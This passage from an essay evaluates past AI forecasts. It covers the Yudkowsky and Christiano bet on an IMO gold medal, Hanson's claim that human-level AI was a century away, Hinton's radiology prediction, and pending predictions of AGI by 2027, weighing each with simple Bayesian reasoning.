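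Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's announcement on 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had performed at gold-medal level under the same rules as human contestants. The model solved every problem except problem 6, which was enough for a gold medal, so Yudkowsky's forecast on the gold medal was better. DeepMind's system had solved problem 6 in 2024, but it did not solve problem 3, which counted as the hardest that year under Christiano's rule. Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem therefore turned out well.

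An AI winning gold was twice as likely by Yudkowsky's odds as by Christiano's (16% versus 8%), so someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky's judgement about two thirds of the weight. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been only 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour (92% versus 84%). Both men thought a gold medal unlikely. Some of the crowd on the betting market had been closer than either of them, since the price stood at 58% before an early trader brought it down to 40%.

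The result is better evidence about these two forecasters than about sudden takeoff. Christiano admitted that neither of them had thought very carefully about the Olympiad. He had also written beforehand that a gold medal would be evidence that powerful AI would come sooner, but that is a separate question from whether it would come suddenly. Epoch AI argues that the medal did not even show much progress in mathematics. The five problems that AI solved were easy or of medium difficulty for the contest, and earlier systems could solve such problems, though less reliably. The sixth was one of the three hardest since 2000. The contest had no problems between these levels of difficulty, so it couldn't show how far AI had come.

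### Hanson's century

In September 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. He based this on what experienced researchers said about progress in their own fields. For example, if a field had come 10% of the way to human level in 20 years, the remaining 90% would take 180 more years at the same speed. He also thought the excitement about AI at the time resembled earlier booms, when people had been just as impressed by the best demonstrations.

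Hanson's forecast that AGI was a century or more away now looks very unlikely to be right, although nobody can strictly score it until everyone agrees that AGI has arrived. He also said that researchers could roughly tell they were not close to AGI. Seven years later, AI is proving famous conjectures and writing most of the code at the leading laboratories.

Hanson was wrong about how fast AI would progress, but that doesn't refute his view that progress comes in many small steps. If a task needs 10,000 small advances, it takes a century at 100 a year and ten years at 1,000 a year. His mistake does weaken his argument that small steps guarantee a long warning.

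He suggested his own test, tracking the number of American jobs automated by machines. He has done much better by that measure. Unemployment has barely changed, and the layoffs that companies blame on AI are a tiny share of all jobs.

### Forecasts of effects in the world

Forecasters have often predicted AI's effects too early, even when they were right about its abilities. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals hired more radiologists, partly because a human doctor still had to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

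This fits the prediction that adoption follows invention slowly. It doesn't show that adoption is easy to forecast, since Hinton's forecast was about a single well-known job and still failed. The safest forecast has been that official statistics would change little in the next year, which would have been right every year so far. Yudkowsky also expects this forecast to hold until shortly before the end of the world, so its success isn't evidence against his view.

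Some bolder forecasts cannot be judged yet. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects that prediction to have clearly failed by mid-2027. It also expects that by early 2027 AI will usually succeed at tasks that would take a skilled research engineer a full working day. Even this second forecast seems uncertain, since OpenAI's figures for October 2026 show agents completing 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

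If the forecast failed in 2027, we would learn more about Anthropic's sense of timing than about thresholds, because all four views allow AGI to come later. Years of smooth progress don't separate the views very well either. To use invented numbers, suppose a record as smooth as the one since 2024 had a 90% chance under Christiano's view and a 70% chance under Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky expects trends to hold until a threshold. Someone who started by giving each view a 50% chance should then give Christiano's 56%. A jump of several years' progress on the index would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky, but it would not rule out Christiano's view completely, because around the time of the Olympiad forecasts Christiano himself gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own test.
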